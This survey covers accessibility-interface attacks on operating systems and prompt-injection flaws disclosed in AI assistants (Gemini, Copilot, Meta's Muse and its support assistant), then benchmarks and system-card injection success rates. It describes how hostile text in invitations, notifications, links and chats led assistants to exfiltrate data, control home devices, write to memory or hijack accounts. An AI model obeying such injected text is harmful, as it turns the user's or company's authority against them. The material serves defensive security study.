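### Programs that press buttons for people

Screen readers, voice control and on-screen keyboards let people use a device when they can't see its display or operate a keyboard, mouse or touchscreen. Operating systems provide accessibility interfaces that let other developers write such tools. A program that uses one can learn when the screen changes, read what each window contains, and send simulated input to other apps. US law encouraged the spread of these interfaces by requiring, from 2001, that the federal government's technology be accessible to people with disabilities.

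Many systems treat a click on "OK" as proof that the user agreed, but a click isn't proof of consent if software with these abilities can produce it.

Jang, Song and colleagues (2014), in *A11y Attacks* ("a11y" is short for "accessibility"), tested the problem on four systems. They assumed that the attacker had one ordinary program on the device, with access to the accessibility interface and no other special rights. They examined whether an accessibility tool confirmed that its input came from the user, whether the operating system limited which programs the tool could control, and whether an app could tell simulated input from real input. They tried to exploit any check that was missing or weak, and described twelve attacks, eleven of them new.

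| System tested | Programs that could use the accessibility interface | Limits that the attacks crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 8.1 | Any program, to control others at its own trust level or lower | Approval for administrator actions; hidden passwords |
| Ubuntu 13.10 | Any program | Separation of ordinary from administrator programs; hidden passwords |
| iOS 6 | Any app that got round Apple's ban on using it | App sandbox; confirmation windows; passcode lock |
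| Android 4.4 | Apps that the user had enabled in the settings | App sandbox and permissions; system settings; hidden passwords |

The attacks generally worked through a program that legitimately held permissions the attacker lacked. On Android, an app with no internet permission could send data out by operating the Gmail app. On Windows, the built-in speech recognition ran with administrator rights regardless of which program had started it. It also accepted sound from the computer's own speakers, so an ordinary program could gain administrator rights by playing synthetic speech.

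Ubuntu's password flaw was a failure of what Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. The ordinary copy command did nothing in a password box, as intended, but the accessibility library had a separate copy function. Its developers had left out the check for password boxes, so it copied the password in readable form.

In all four systems, buttons and text boxes handled simulated input through the same code as real touches and clicks, and this design decision was behind most of the flaws. Apps built from standard parts worked with accessibility tools without extra effort from their developers, but every tool could also operate every button by default. A developer who wanted to protect one button had to build a custom version of it.

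Jang and colleagues reported all the flaws they found to the affected companies. Apple had learned of the simulated-touch method in May 2013 and removed the flaws behind it in iOS 7 that year. The attacks on the other three systems still worked on the latest releases when the paper appeared. All four tested versions are now obsolete. The researchers did much of the work by hand and did not claim to have found every flaw. They conceded that a person watching the screen might notice windows opening and buttons changing, although a hostile program could wait until the user was away.

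### Hiding the simulated clicks

In *Cloak and Dagger*, Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues (2017) removed that obstacle on Android by combining the accessibility service with the permission to draw over other apps. Chat apps use the drawing permission to show a small floating window. A hostile app could use it to cover the screen with a harmless picture while operating other apps underneath through the accessibility service. It could also disguise the settings page so that the user switched on the accessibility service without realising it.

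Android granted the drawing permission automatically to apps from Google's official store. Of 4,455 top apps in the store, 454 (about 10 per cent) requested it. Only 24 used the accessibility service, and 17 used both. None of the 24 was purely for people with disabilities; most were security tools such as password managers and antivirus programs. To test the store's review, the researchers submitted an app that requested both permissions and contained undisguised code for downloading and running other programs. Google approved it within hours.

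The researchers tried the attacks on 20 people from a research institution, who believed they were testing a new security mechanism. Each person used a prepared phone to follow a short tutorial and log in to Facebook with a test account. They did both tasks twice, once under attack and once not, in random order. During the attacks, the hostile app gained accessibility access, installed a second app with every permission, and captured the password. None of the participants suspected anything. Two noticed glitches caused by bugs in the prototype but didn't connect them with an attack. Even after the researchers revealed that the app was malicious and let everyone inspect the phone, nobody could work out what it had done.

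The experiment shows that the attacks worked on real phones and that people could fail to notice them. It doesn't show how many phone owners would install such an app. The participants were few and came from one institution. They used a phone that held nothing of their own, which may have made them less watchful. On the other hand, they could compare the attack with a normal run, which a real victim couldn't do.

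At the Black Hat security conference, Fratantonio and colleagues linked the ability to click "like a user" to the confused deputy problem. The app that receives the click has the permission and uses it for whichever program produced the click.

Google promptly acknowledged the problems but had no comprehensive fix when the paper appeared, because many of the flaws came from Android's basic design. Android Police (2017) reported that the researchers had first contacted Google nine months earlier and that several flaws remained in the most recent version of Android. Fratantonio and colleagues' project page listed Android 5.1.1, 6.0.1 and 7.1.2 as vulnerable. The researchers believed Google kept granting the drawing permission automatically because a prompt would interrupt hundreds of millions of people who used apps such as Facebook and Uber. The next version, Android O, included new protections,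 but Bisson warned in *Android ‘design shortcomings’ allow for Cloak and Dagger series of attacks* that many users would wait a long time for them.

*How Android’s UI Security is Undermined by Accessibility* (2018) reports that an accessibility service could still record the screen on Android 8.0 and 8.1, as it could on the three earlier versions in the comparison. The researchers found 99.25 per cent of 1,100 top apps vulnerable to their attacks. They sent Google seven reports, and Google marked three of them "won't fix".

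### The cost of closing the interface

As a possible remedy, Fratantonio and colleagues proposed that developers mark buttons and text boxes as security-sensitive. While a marked item was on the screen, Android would hide anything drawn by other apps, refuse simulated clicks on the item and withhold its contents from accessibility services.

For someone who can't touch the screen, though, simulated clicks may be the only way to press any button. If Android refuses them on a consent prompt, that person has to ask somebody else to grant the permission. A blind person needs a screen reader to read out a login code from the bank, which is the sort of text the proposal would hide. These users would lose access when privacy and independence matter most, such as when entering a password or approving a payment.

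Fratantonio and colleagues acknowledged some of these drawbacks. They suggested exempting tools that carry the system's own digital signature, which would keep a phone's built-in screen reader working. The exemption wouldn't help people who rely on specialised tools from other developers, such as software for braille displays. Security tools such as password managers would also be affected, because they draw over login pages to offer help. For those, the researchers proposed a standard pop-up with a fixed appearance that would name the app requesting it.

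Jang and colleagues had suggested changes that preserve more of what these tools do. The first was to separate permission to read the screen from permission to control it, since a screen reader may need only to read. They also wanted consent prompts that disabled people could answer directly. The system could read a request aloud to a blind user, who would answer by pressing one of two keyboard keys that are easy to find by touch. A person with limited movement could say "yes" or "no" to a speech recogniser limited to those words. The researchers accepted that this would not suit everyone.

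Splitting the permissions to read and to act would restrain an assistant less than it would restrain a screen reader, because an assistant that operates apps through their screens needs both. The separate prompt is more promising, as long as the assistant's simulated input can't reach it. Some assistants don't depend on the accessibility service. The one on China's Doubao phone, for example, used a separate system permission to simulate input.

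### VoiceOver's trusted position on the Mac

On Apple's computers, a system called Transparency, Consent, and Control requires apps to get the user's consent before they can access the microphone, camera or private files. VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, has much broader access than an ordinary app. In 2025 the security researcher Mickey Jin found that other programs could borrow that access.

*macOS Flaw Enables Silent Bypass of Apple Privacy Controls* (Underhill, 2026) describes two weaknesses. macOS trusted programs that carried Apple's digital signature without checking whether someone had modified them, so an attacker could run code inside a trusted program. An attacker could also alter a program after it had passed the security check but before the action took place. Together, these weaknesses let a hostile program use VoiceOver's permissions to control other apps, read private files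 and record from the microphone, all without a consent prompt. The attacker needed a program running on the Mac but did not need administrator rights.

Apple fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-43530, in macOS 26.2, released on 12 December 2025. According to Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.2* (2025), an app may have been able to access "sensitive user data", and Apple fixed this with "improved checks". Intruder's *CVE-2025-43530* lists the other fixed versions and a medium severity score of 5.5 out of 10. As of 6 January 2026, Underhill knew of no attacks that had used the flaw. The update also fixed two related problems. A person using Voice Control, Apple's tool for operating a computer by speech, might have been able to transcribe another user's activity, and password fields could become visible while someone controlled a device remotely through FaceTime.

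The Settings app on Android 2.2 had accepted messages from any sender. macOS did check the sender, but Apple's signature shows only who made a program, not whose instructions it is following. A phone manufacturer's own assistant is trusted in the same way. One flaw doesn't show how common such mistakes are in current systems, but this one occurred in a component that Apple had given unusual access, more than a decade after Jang and colleagues warned about accessibility tools.

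### Voices at the lock screen

Voice assistants created a related problem because people want to make a call or set an alarm without unlocking the phone. Jang and colleagues listed what Siri would do on a locked iPhone in 2013: make calls, send texts and emails, post to Twitter and Facebook, look up contacts, and read or change the calendar. Siri did not check whose voice it heard, so anyone holding the phone could use these functions without the passcode.

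Motorola's Moto X listened for a fixed phrase that its owner had recorded, spoken in the owner's voice. But a recording of the owner also worked, and once the assistant was awake, the phone accepted commands in any voice. Also in 2014, Diao and colleagues used speech to reach functions through Android's voice assistant that the lock screen was supposed to block. Until Microsoft fixed a similar weakness in 2018, the Windows assistant Cortana let someone at a locked computer reach functions that should have required the owner to sign in.

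Windows speech recognition, like Hardy's compiler, became dangerous when someone changed the authority around it. According to a 2007 report, sound played near a computer could control Windows Vista. This seemed minor because the owner had to have switched speech recognition on, and spoken commands could not get past the prompt for administrator approval. Microsoft later changed when that prompt appeared, and by 2013 Jang and colleagues could start speech recognition from an ordinary program and obtain administrator rights through it. MIT Technology Review (2014) described the result as malware that could "talk its way into" running commands.

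Better voice recognition would stop a stranger who picks up the phone, but not one whose message the assistant reads at the owner's request.

### When the deputy is a language model

In nearly all these studies, the attacker needed either a program on the device or physical access to it. Defenders could therefore intervene, since Google could reject an app from its store and an owner could remove one from the device. An assistant that reads messages can be misled by someone with neither kind of access, so those defences come too late or don't apply.

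Repairs for AI assistants are also less complete. Google could fix the Settings app by having it ignore messages from other apps, because those messages had no legitimate purpose. A mail assistant has to read mail from other people to do its job, so it can't be fixed the same way.

Static analysis is also less useful for assistants. In an ordinary app, a tool like Felt and colleagues' can look for a path from an open component to a protected action. In an assistant, any text that reaches the model might influence a call to any function the model can use, so the tool would report a path to every one of those functions. That list is still useful because it puts an upper bound on the harm a misled assistant could do. To measure how often hostile text succeeds, researchers have to run the model on such text and count the successes.

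## Disclosed flaws in assistants people use

Since 2025, security researchers have published several ways to mislead or take over AI assistants that people were already using. Each publication describes in detail how one failure happened, but not how common such failures are. The details worth comparing are who could direct the assistant, whose authority it used, which boundary failed, how the company fixed the flaw, and whether anyone found real attacks.

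### Calendar invitations and Gemini

In February 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair told Google that anyone able to send a Gemini user an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document could use it to direct the assistant. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes their tests on the live versions of Gemini's web app, its phone app and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. In most tests, they put the hostile text in a calendar invitation, where it had no effect until the account's owner asked Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini then read the invitation with the rest of the calendar and treated the hostile text as instructions.

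The attacker needed the victim's email address, but no access to the phone and no malicious app on it. The attack also depended on whether the victim's Google Calendar was set to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. Limiting it to known senders would keep out most strangers but not a spouse, a boss or a former friend, all of whom the researchers count as plausible attackers.

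Gemini acted with its user's authority. In the tests, it deleted calendar events, opened the windows of a connected home and switched on the boiler. In separate tests, it sent the titles of six meetings and the subject of an email to an outside server. On Android, it could also open other apps. When it opened Zoom and joined the attacker's meeting, Zoom supplied the camera access. This is the kind of permission re-delegation that Felt and colleagues had measured between ordinary Android apps.

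Google had built a boundary inside Gemini that should have prevented some of this. A central model planned each task and handed parts of it to specialised agents, such as those for the calendar and the home. Only the central model could start an agent, and each agent's working text stayed private, so the calendar agent could not directly open a window in the home. But the calendar agent returned its results, including the attacker's text, to the central model, which could call the home agent. Felt and colleagues had knowingly left the same gap for replies in their Android defence.

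### How the researchers rated the risk

Nassi and colleagues rated 14 threats with a method adapted from a security standard for cars. Each rating combines the severity of the harm with a likelihood, which is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. A typical attack by invitation scored 3 for needing only ordinary equipment, 2 for needing moderate skill and 3 for being possible at any time. It scored 2 for needing the victim's email address, 3 for taking less than a day to prepare and 2 for depending on something users do often:

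(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5.

The method labels any average of 2.4 or more "very likely". The label describes how easily someone could mount the attack, not how often anyone tries.

| Rating | Threats |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming the user's video; opening windows at home; stealing emails; a worm that spreads through stolen contacts |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details; phishing |
| High | Abusive speech; switching on the boiler; switching lights; locating the user |
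| Medium | Spam; deleting events; downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

The paper's headline figure is 73 per cent of threats rated high or above, although ten out of fourteen is 71 per cent. The evidence for the threats also varies. The researchers inferred the worm threat from their test on stealing emails, and for disinformation they relied on an earlier demonstration by another researcher, Johann Rehberger.

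They then estimated how far a set of defences would reduce the risk. The defences included separating the agents' text more strictly, checking each agent's inputs and outputs, and asking the user before outside content leads to an action. Another would compare the assistant's actions with and without the outside content and, if they differ, ask the user. The researchers rated every threat medium or lower with all of these defences in place.

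That result depends on assumed scores, because the team did not test the defences together. It assumed that an attacker would now need expertise in AI, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months of work. The average falls to (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6, or about 1.17, just below the method's boundary of 1.2 between "unlikely" and "moderately likely". If any one of the six scores were a point higher, six threats would return to a high rating. The original ratings are less sensitive to such changes, since taking a point off any one score would leave all ten of the serious threats at high or above.

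Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences, and said in a statement of 26 June 2025 that it had deployed them to all users. Gemini would now ask for confirmation before more operations involving a user's mail and documents, several apps at once, or connected devices. Google also tightened its handling of suspicious links and improved its classifiers, which are models trained to recognise injected instructions. It reran the researchers' attacks and many variations in internal tests and reported that the defences were robust, but gave no success rates. In the statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had carried them out on the live product and sent Google the videos. Neither Google nor the researchers reported any real attack that used these techniques.

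### Notifications on Android

Less than eight weeks after Google's statement, Or Yair, one of the three researchers, reported a way around the new defences. Yair leads a research team at the security company SafeBreach, which describes his work in *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026). This time the hostile text came in a phone notification. An attacker could send the text through any app that shows notifications of incoming messages, including WhatsApp, Slack, Signal and ordinary texting, but then had to wait for the phone's owner to ask Gemini to read the notifications aloud.

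Google's defences stopped the old technique every time Yair tried it. From further trials he inferred that Gemini now checked whether the user had just agreed to the action. He then found ways to make a user's "yes" to a harmless question count as approval of a different action that the user did not know they were being asked about. Unlike the simulated clicks that Jang and colleagues studied, this agreement came from a real person, but Gemini's record of the conversation linked it to the other action. Drivers were especially exposed because they rely on what the assistant says and seldom look at the screen.

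With the confirmation check defeated, SafeBreach could again achieve almost every outcome the earlier fixes were thought to prevent, including control of home devices and video streaming through Zoom. The Zoom demonstration relied partly on a test phone the researchers had configured for it. Yair also achieved two things the earlier study had not. He could make Gemini announce a false message as if it came from one of the owner's real contacts, without knowing the contact's name in advance, and he could plant false information in Gemini's long-term memory or schedule a daily action. Gemini's memory is tied to the user's Google account, so a message to someone's phone might affect what Gemini did later on their tablet or smart speaker.

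Yair reported the flaw on 17 August 2025. Google confirmed on 14 November that an improved classifier had stopped the scenarios he described, and SafeBreach published the details on 3 June 2026. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* gives the same sequence. *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* (Jungco, 2026) adds that Google made the change on its own servers, so users had nothing to install, and that researchers found no evidence of real attacks. The flaw has no CVE number, the identifier used for software flaws in public catalogues. Users can also remove this route by switching off Gemini's permission to read and reply to notifications, but they lose a feature that is most useful when their hands are busy.

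A better classifier makes it harder for hostile text to pass as harmless, but notifications still reach a model that can operate the owner's home. SafeBreach argues that attacks will continue as long as one model receives both trusted instructions and outside text. SafeBreach sells security services, so it benefits from such warnings, but its own result supports this one. Google knew about the first attack, had months to respond and gave the work high priority, yet a single researcher soon achieved most of the same outcomes. He did not need the cluster of processors that the earlier risk estimate had assumed, though Google's defences were not exactly those the estimate covered.

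### A link that could direct Copilot

TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes a flaw that the security firm Varonis found in Microsoft's Copilot and called CoSnitch. The attack required the victim to click a link, which would open Copilot and make it carry out the attacker's instructions with the victim's authority. Copilot could then send what it found to the attacker.

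How much data the flaw exposed depended on which services the victim had already allowed Copilot to access. If the victim had connected none, the attacker could obtain only what the victim had told Copilot in conversation. If the victim had connected Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar, the attacker could have Copilot search those too, including for passwords in old emails.

Varonis also found that a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's permanent memory of a user when the user asked for a summary of the page. The instructions would stay there even if the user changed their password, which normally shuts out an intruder who has stolen it.

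Microsoft published its record of the flaw, CVE-2026-24301, on 18 August 2026. In it, Microsoft names the web version of Copilot, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10, and says that it has fully mitigated the flaw and that nobody exploited it. Varonis also found no evidence of abuse. According to TechRadar, Varonis had notified Microsoft in December 2025, about eight months before the fix, and Microsoft has not disclosed what it changed.

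Copilot products had similar flaws before this one. GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2026-26136* (2026) lists another information leak in Copilot, which Microsoft published that March. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), from the same week, covers a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version built into Microsoft's office programs. The affected products included its Android app. An outsider could again use injected commands to obtain information. The entry records no exploitation.

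### Hostile software already on the Mac

An outsider could direct Gemini and Copilot through text. Two flaws on Apple computers, by contrast, required the attacker to first have a program running on the victim's machine. Such a program can already do some harm, but it still needs the user's consent to reach private files.

Microsoft's security researchers found that a program could get around this restriction through Spotlight, the Mac's search tool. Spotlight has to read private files to index them, and it accepts plug-ins for particular file types. To keep plug-ins from leaking what they read, Apple barred each one from reading or writing any file except the one being indexed. But a hostile plug-in could still pass on the file's contents by routes Apple had not blocked. The program that installed the plug-in needed no permission to read the files, because Spotlight's indexing service had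 it.

The files at risk included databases kept by Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. According to Microsoft, a thief could have used the databases about the user's pictures to learn where and when the user took them, which people the software recognised, what the user had searched for, and details of recently deleted photos. Other stored files held summaries of emails and notes written with ChatGPT. Apple syncs some labels, such as the names attached to faces, across all devices on an iCloud account, so a program on a Mac could also collect information about the owner's iPhone.

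An attacker could exploit CVE-2025-31199 without misleading the assistant, and the flaw would have exposed the Downloads folder even on a Mac with no AI features. Apple Intelligence added a more valuable target because, to be useful, it had already sorted the user's personal data by person, place and date, much as Microsoft's Recall had gathered the contents of a PC's screen. Apple fixed the flaw in an update to macOS Sequoia on 31 March 2025. Microsoft published its account that July and reported no attacks.

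A flaw in Meta's Muse assistant let a hostile program take control of it. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 and released a Mac app nine days later. With the user's permission, the app can reach local files, messages, notes and the calendar. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed the flaw on 21 September. A program running under the user's account, without special macOS permissions, could capture the token that controlled the agent and use it to give Muse orders. In Wardle's demonstration, a hijacked session obtained the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona and started a Bluetooth scan on the phone. *Meta Muse Flaw Exposed Mac Users* (Gonzales, 2026) also describes the danger as malware using permissions people had already granted Muse.

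Meta removed the setting behind the flaw within a day, and Wardle confirmed on 22 September that the fix worked. David Singleton of Meta described the flaw as a local privilege escalation, meaning that an attacker needed to have software on the Mac already to exploit it. Wardle agreed but pointed out that attackers can trick people into running such software. Neither Columbus nor Gonzales reports any real attacks.

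Meta's protections for Muse's cloud service stayed intact. Each user's agent runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the others. Columbus explains that Meta stores the keys to connected services outside the part of the system where the agent runs, and that a separate program called Sentinel approves the agent's use of them. This makes it hard for a misled agent to give the keys away. It probably protects less against a thief who has the user's token, since the thief doesn't need the keys if the agent will use them on request.

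### Meta's support assistant

In all these cases, the attacker reached the victim through something on the victim's own device or account. Meta's AI support assistant, by contrast, was outside any operating system and acted with Meta's authority over users' accounts. In 2026, people got the assistant to change accounts that were not theirs by asking it to. According to Jungco, attackers used this to hijack the Obama White House's Instagram account.

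*Meta AI's recent hack is a terrifying wake-up call* (Ulanoff, 2026) treats prompt injection as a form of social engineering, the old practice of talking an employee into granting access. The comparison fits this case well because the attackers talked to the assistant directly and didn't need to hide instructions in a document for someone else's assistant to read.

This is also the closest of the recent cases to Hardy's compiler, because the assistant had rights to the account that the requester lacked. Limiting the assistant to the rights it shared with the requester would have prevented the hijacking, but Meta would have to know who was asking, and people often contact support because they have lost the password that would prove their identity.

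Owners of the hijacked Instagram accounts could do little in advance to protect them. A user worried about Gemini can withdraw its access to notifications, but Instagram users were exposed even if they had never opened the support assistant, because Meta had given the relevant permission to its own software.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who could direct the actions | Authority used | Boundary that failed | Fix and status | Real attacks |
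|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, calendar invitations | Anyone able to send the user an invitation, email or document | The user's | Separation between Gemini's agents | Confirmations, link checks and classifiers, announced June 2025; later bypassed | None reported |
| Gemini, Android notifications | Anyone able to message the user | The user's | Check that the user had agreed | Improved classifier, confirmed November 2025 | None found |
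| macOS Spotlight | A program on the Mac | The indexing service's | Consent for private files | macOS update, March 2025 | None reported |
| Muse for Mac | A program on the Mac | The user's, as granted to Muse | Protection of the token that controls the agent | Setting removed, September 2026; confirmed by the finder | None reported |
| Copilot | Anyone who got the user to click a link | The user's, including connected services | Separation of the user's instructions from an outsider's | Change on Microsoft's servers, August 2026; details undisclosed | None found |
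| Meta's support assistant | Anyone who asked it | Meta's | Check on who owned the account | Not confirmed | Yes |

Four of the six flaws required no malicious program on the victim's device, so app-store reviews and antivirus software had nothing to catch.

The kind of flaw seems to affect how well a fix lasts. Apple and Meta each fixed a specific flaw in ordinary code, and Wardle could check Meta's fix on his own machine. Google's fix for notifications relied on a classifier that must judge every new piece of text, and an attacker can keep rewording the text until one version passes. Two Gemini cases are too few to establish a rule, but the second attack is what one would expect if the first fix had made known attacks harder without preventing outside text from triggering the assistant's actions.

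Three of the cases involved stored information. Apple Intelligence's databases were worth stealing, and in Gemini and Copilot an attacker could write to the assistant's memory and influence it long afterwards. Closing the flaw isn't enough to recover from such an attack, because the planted text may still be in memory. In its advisory *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*, Sri Lanka's computer emergency team (Sri Lanka CERT) therefore recommends that Copilot users review the assistant's memory for suspicious entries and disconnect services they don't need.

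That second piece of advice applies to every case except Meta's support assistant, though only partly to Spotlight. What the assistant could reach limited the damage an attacker could do. Gemini could open a window only in a home whose owner had connected the windows, and Copilot could search only the mailboxes its users had linked. Users can set these limits without knowing anything about the next flaw, but each limit also removes some of what they wanted the assistant to do.

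### What case reports leave out

Researchers tend to choose products that are popular, familiar or likely to bring a reward. Gemini appears twice in the table partly because Yair went back to a system he already knew. Its two entries are not evidence that it is less secure than Siri, which has none. Researchers also seldom publish attempts that fail. Yair did mention that his first technique stopped working, but he was explaining how he found another, and he might not have published an article if Google's defences had held.

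Companies find flaws that outsiders never hear about. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) describes several weaknesses in the virtual machines that isolate Muse's users, based on internal documents and an anonymous source at Meta. The source said at least one could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive internal databases. Meta's engineers began urgent work on 27 August 2026, twelve days before the launch, and restricted what the agents and their host machines could connect to. According to an internal post, the work lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it may have continued after the launch. The source called some of the protections "half-baked", while a Meta spokesperson said the company was proud of its work to make Muse safe. Without the leak, the public would have known about the Muse flaw on users' Macs but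 not about a potentially more serious one in Meta's data centres.

Outsiders often can't verify a repair. When a company changes software on its own servers, every user gets the change at once, but outsiders have no old and new versions to compare. Microsoft's own statement is the main evidence that the Copilot flaw is gone. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24301* (2026) showed in September that the flaw had not yet been analysed for the US government's vulnerability database. Advice to customers also differed. Sri Lanka CERT told organisations to make sure Copilot had the latest security fixes, but according to Microsoft's record, customers need to do nothing.

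Real attacks may also go unnoticed, so the lack of evidence for them is only weak reassurance. Using a stolen password from another country may trigger an alarm, but an assistant that sends an email on a stranger's instructions does so from the owner's account, with valid permission, and the log may look normal. Detection then depends on who can see the log. Columbus found that Muse shows individual users what it has done but gives an employer's security team no central view, even if staff have connected it to company accounts. Microsoft credits three finders in its record of the Copilot flaw, only one of them from Varonis, and if they worked independently, an attacker could have found it too.

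Incident databases can blur the difference between a demonstration and an attack. The OECD's monitor sorts events into hazards and incidents. Its *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* labels the notification flaw an incident because researchers had exploited it in demonstrations. Software wrote that assessment, and the site warns that its entries do not represent the OECD's official views. Anyone counting incidents there would include Yair's experiments on his own devices along with the hijacking of a stranger's Instagram account.

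The main limitation of these reports is that they can't be used to estimate a user's risk. That would require knowing how many hostile messages people receive, how many of those an assistant reads, and how often it obeys them. Muse passed 2.5 million downloads in its first 13 days, according to the research firm Sensor Tower, but downloads indicate the number of possible victims, not the number of attempted attacks. The 73 per cent in the Gemini study is a share of the threats that the researchers chose to rate. Researchers who test an assistant on a fixed set of hostile texts can at least count the attacks that fail as well as those that succeed.

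## Controlled tests of agents that read hostile content

In a controlled test, researchers set up an artificial desktop, phone or set of accounts, repeatedly give an agent hostile text to read, and record what it does each time. The success rate depends on the tasks and attacks they choose.

### How researchers build a test

Most tests follow a format established in 2024 by AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. Researchers give the agent a legitimate task, such as summarising an inbox, and place hostile text where the agent will read it, perhaps in one of the emails. The text contains an instruction the user did not give, such as to forward other messages to an outsider. The researchers then score separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it followed the hostile instruction.

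Either score can mislead on its own. An agent that refuses to open any email will never obey a hostile one, but it is useless. An agent can also obey the attack by forwarding the messages and still deliver a good summary, so a completed task doesn't show that the attack failed.

An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent. *MobileInject* (2026), a test of phone agents, reports how often each model completed legitimate tasks under attack. GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.6V each completed none in nine of the ten attack categories and 11 per cent in the other. The hostile text may have diverted them, or the tasks may have been too hard for them. Researchers need to run the same tasks without the hostile text to tell which.

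Many newer tests use a program to score outcomes instead of having a person or another model judge the agent's replies. For example, if the hostile text contains an instruction to send a message, the program looks for that message on the device. Results also depend on when the program checks. *MobileInject* checks after every action and ends the run as soon as the agent has achieved either the user's goal or the attacker's. An agent that finishes the user's task first is therefore stopped before it can follow the hostile instructions, though on a real phone it might go on to do so.

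### Whole desktops and phones

Tests that use a whole desktop or phone require an agent to navigate windows, menus and apps on its own, as an OS-integrated assistant must. Several of the desktop tests build on OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark that measures whether agents can complete ordinary tasks on a full operating system.

Kuntz and colleagues adapted that kind of environment for OS-Harm in 2025. The benchmark covers three sources of harm: a user who deliberately asks for something harmful, prompt injection, and misbehaviour by the model. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) joined an OSWorld desktop to isolated copies of web platforms, so one test could start on a website and end with damage on the computer. A browser-only test would miss harm that an assistant did to the user's files after reading a web page. For each case, the researchers specify the hostile text and its location, the starting state of the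 system, and a program that checks whether the harm occurred.

*OSGuard* (2026) criticizes many of these tests for making the harmful goal or the hostile setting explicit. Its own tasks have an innocent user and no attacker, and the danger comes from the state of the computer when the agent acts. For example, an instruction to clear out a folder might be harmless unless the folder holds the only copy of a file.

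Phones limit where an outsider can put hostile text. Someone who controls a web page can hide text in its code, but *MobileProbe* (2026) explains that Android's sandbox largely prevents an outsider from altering another app's screens that way. The attacker has to rely on content the app normally displays, such as a message or a post. Researchers have mostly found these places by hand, one app at a time, and written each attack individually. A low attack success rate on such a test may therefore mean only that the researchers missed the places where an attack would have worked.

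*MobileWorldSafety* (2026) tests agents across 13 real Android apps, including mail, calendar, messages, files, maps, shopping and two social or workplace networks. The apps run in emulators, which are software copies of a phone, and the benchmark inspects the state of the emulated phone at the end of each run. Five servers also give agents outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The benchmark places hostile content in the tools' replies and in app screens and data that an agent would naturally come across. It therefore covers two of the ways an assistant acts, through simulated input and through structured function calls. An agent that rejects suspicious text on the screen could still act on the same text when a function call returns it.

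*MobileInject* runs more cases for each combination of model and controlling software, with 108. Each case starts from a saved state of the emulated phone, so every agent faces the same conditions. The attacks include unauthorised transactions, leaks of private data, destruction of data, and phishing.

Some phone studies are too small to give precise success rates for attacks. *Not an A11y* (2026) examined how Android's accessibility features expose agents to hostile text, using two agent frameworks, two language models and one family of devices. It ran each combination five times, so every rate is a multiple of 20 per cent. An attack that works 45 per cent of the time would fail all five runs about one time in 20. For this reason, the researchers describe their rates as descriptive. Most of their tests counted an attack as successful if the agent disclosed the phone's build number. This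 is a safe and consistent way to detect that hostile text has taken over, but it doesn't show that the same agent would have made a payment.

### Rates from the laboratories' system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests dated 1 September, includes tests of agents that control a computer through its screen. The security company Gray Swan supplied the attacker, an AI system called Shade that refines its attacks based on what works. Gray Swan had optimised Shade on the same 14 scenarios used in the test. Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario and succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts, a rate of 0.07 per cent.

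The table compares that result with those of earlier Claude models on the same kind of test, without additional safeguards against injection. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking (tested by February 2026) | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5, thinking | 2.50% | 6 of 14 (43%) |
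| Claude Sonnet 5, thinking | 2.25% | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Claude Opus 5, no thinking | 3.57% | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Claude Opus 5, thinking | 0.18% | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1, thinking | 0.07% | 2 of 14 (14%) |

VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's February system card. Between February and September, the success rate for a single attempt fell about 250-fold, but the share of scenarios that Shade or its predecessor could break within 200 attempts fell only about fivefold. The fivefold drop matters more to someone facing a patient attacker, but it is less certain because only 14 scenarios were tested. If they were a random sample of all possible scenarios, breaking two of them would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 2 to 43 per cent.

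A model's configuration can also make it much easier to mislead. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded about 20 times more often when it ran without thinking. Fable 5.1 doesn't answer every request itself, because a filter for dangerous cybersecurity or biology material can hand a request to an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to 10 per cent of requests in the screen-control test, and one of the two successful attacks came through the older model. In a harder set of coding tests, a stronger version of Shade succeeded in 57 per cent of attempts, and every success came through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so the filter had made these attacks easier by passing requests to the older model.

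Attackers that adapt to a defence succeed more often than fixed test sets suggest. Their success also depends heavily on their training. In coding tests against Opus 5 with thinking, an earlier version of the adaptive attacker Shade succeeded in 2.7 per cent of attempts, while a stronger version succeeded in 91 per cent.

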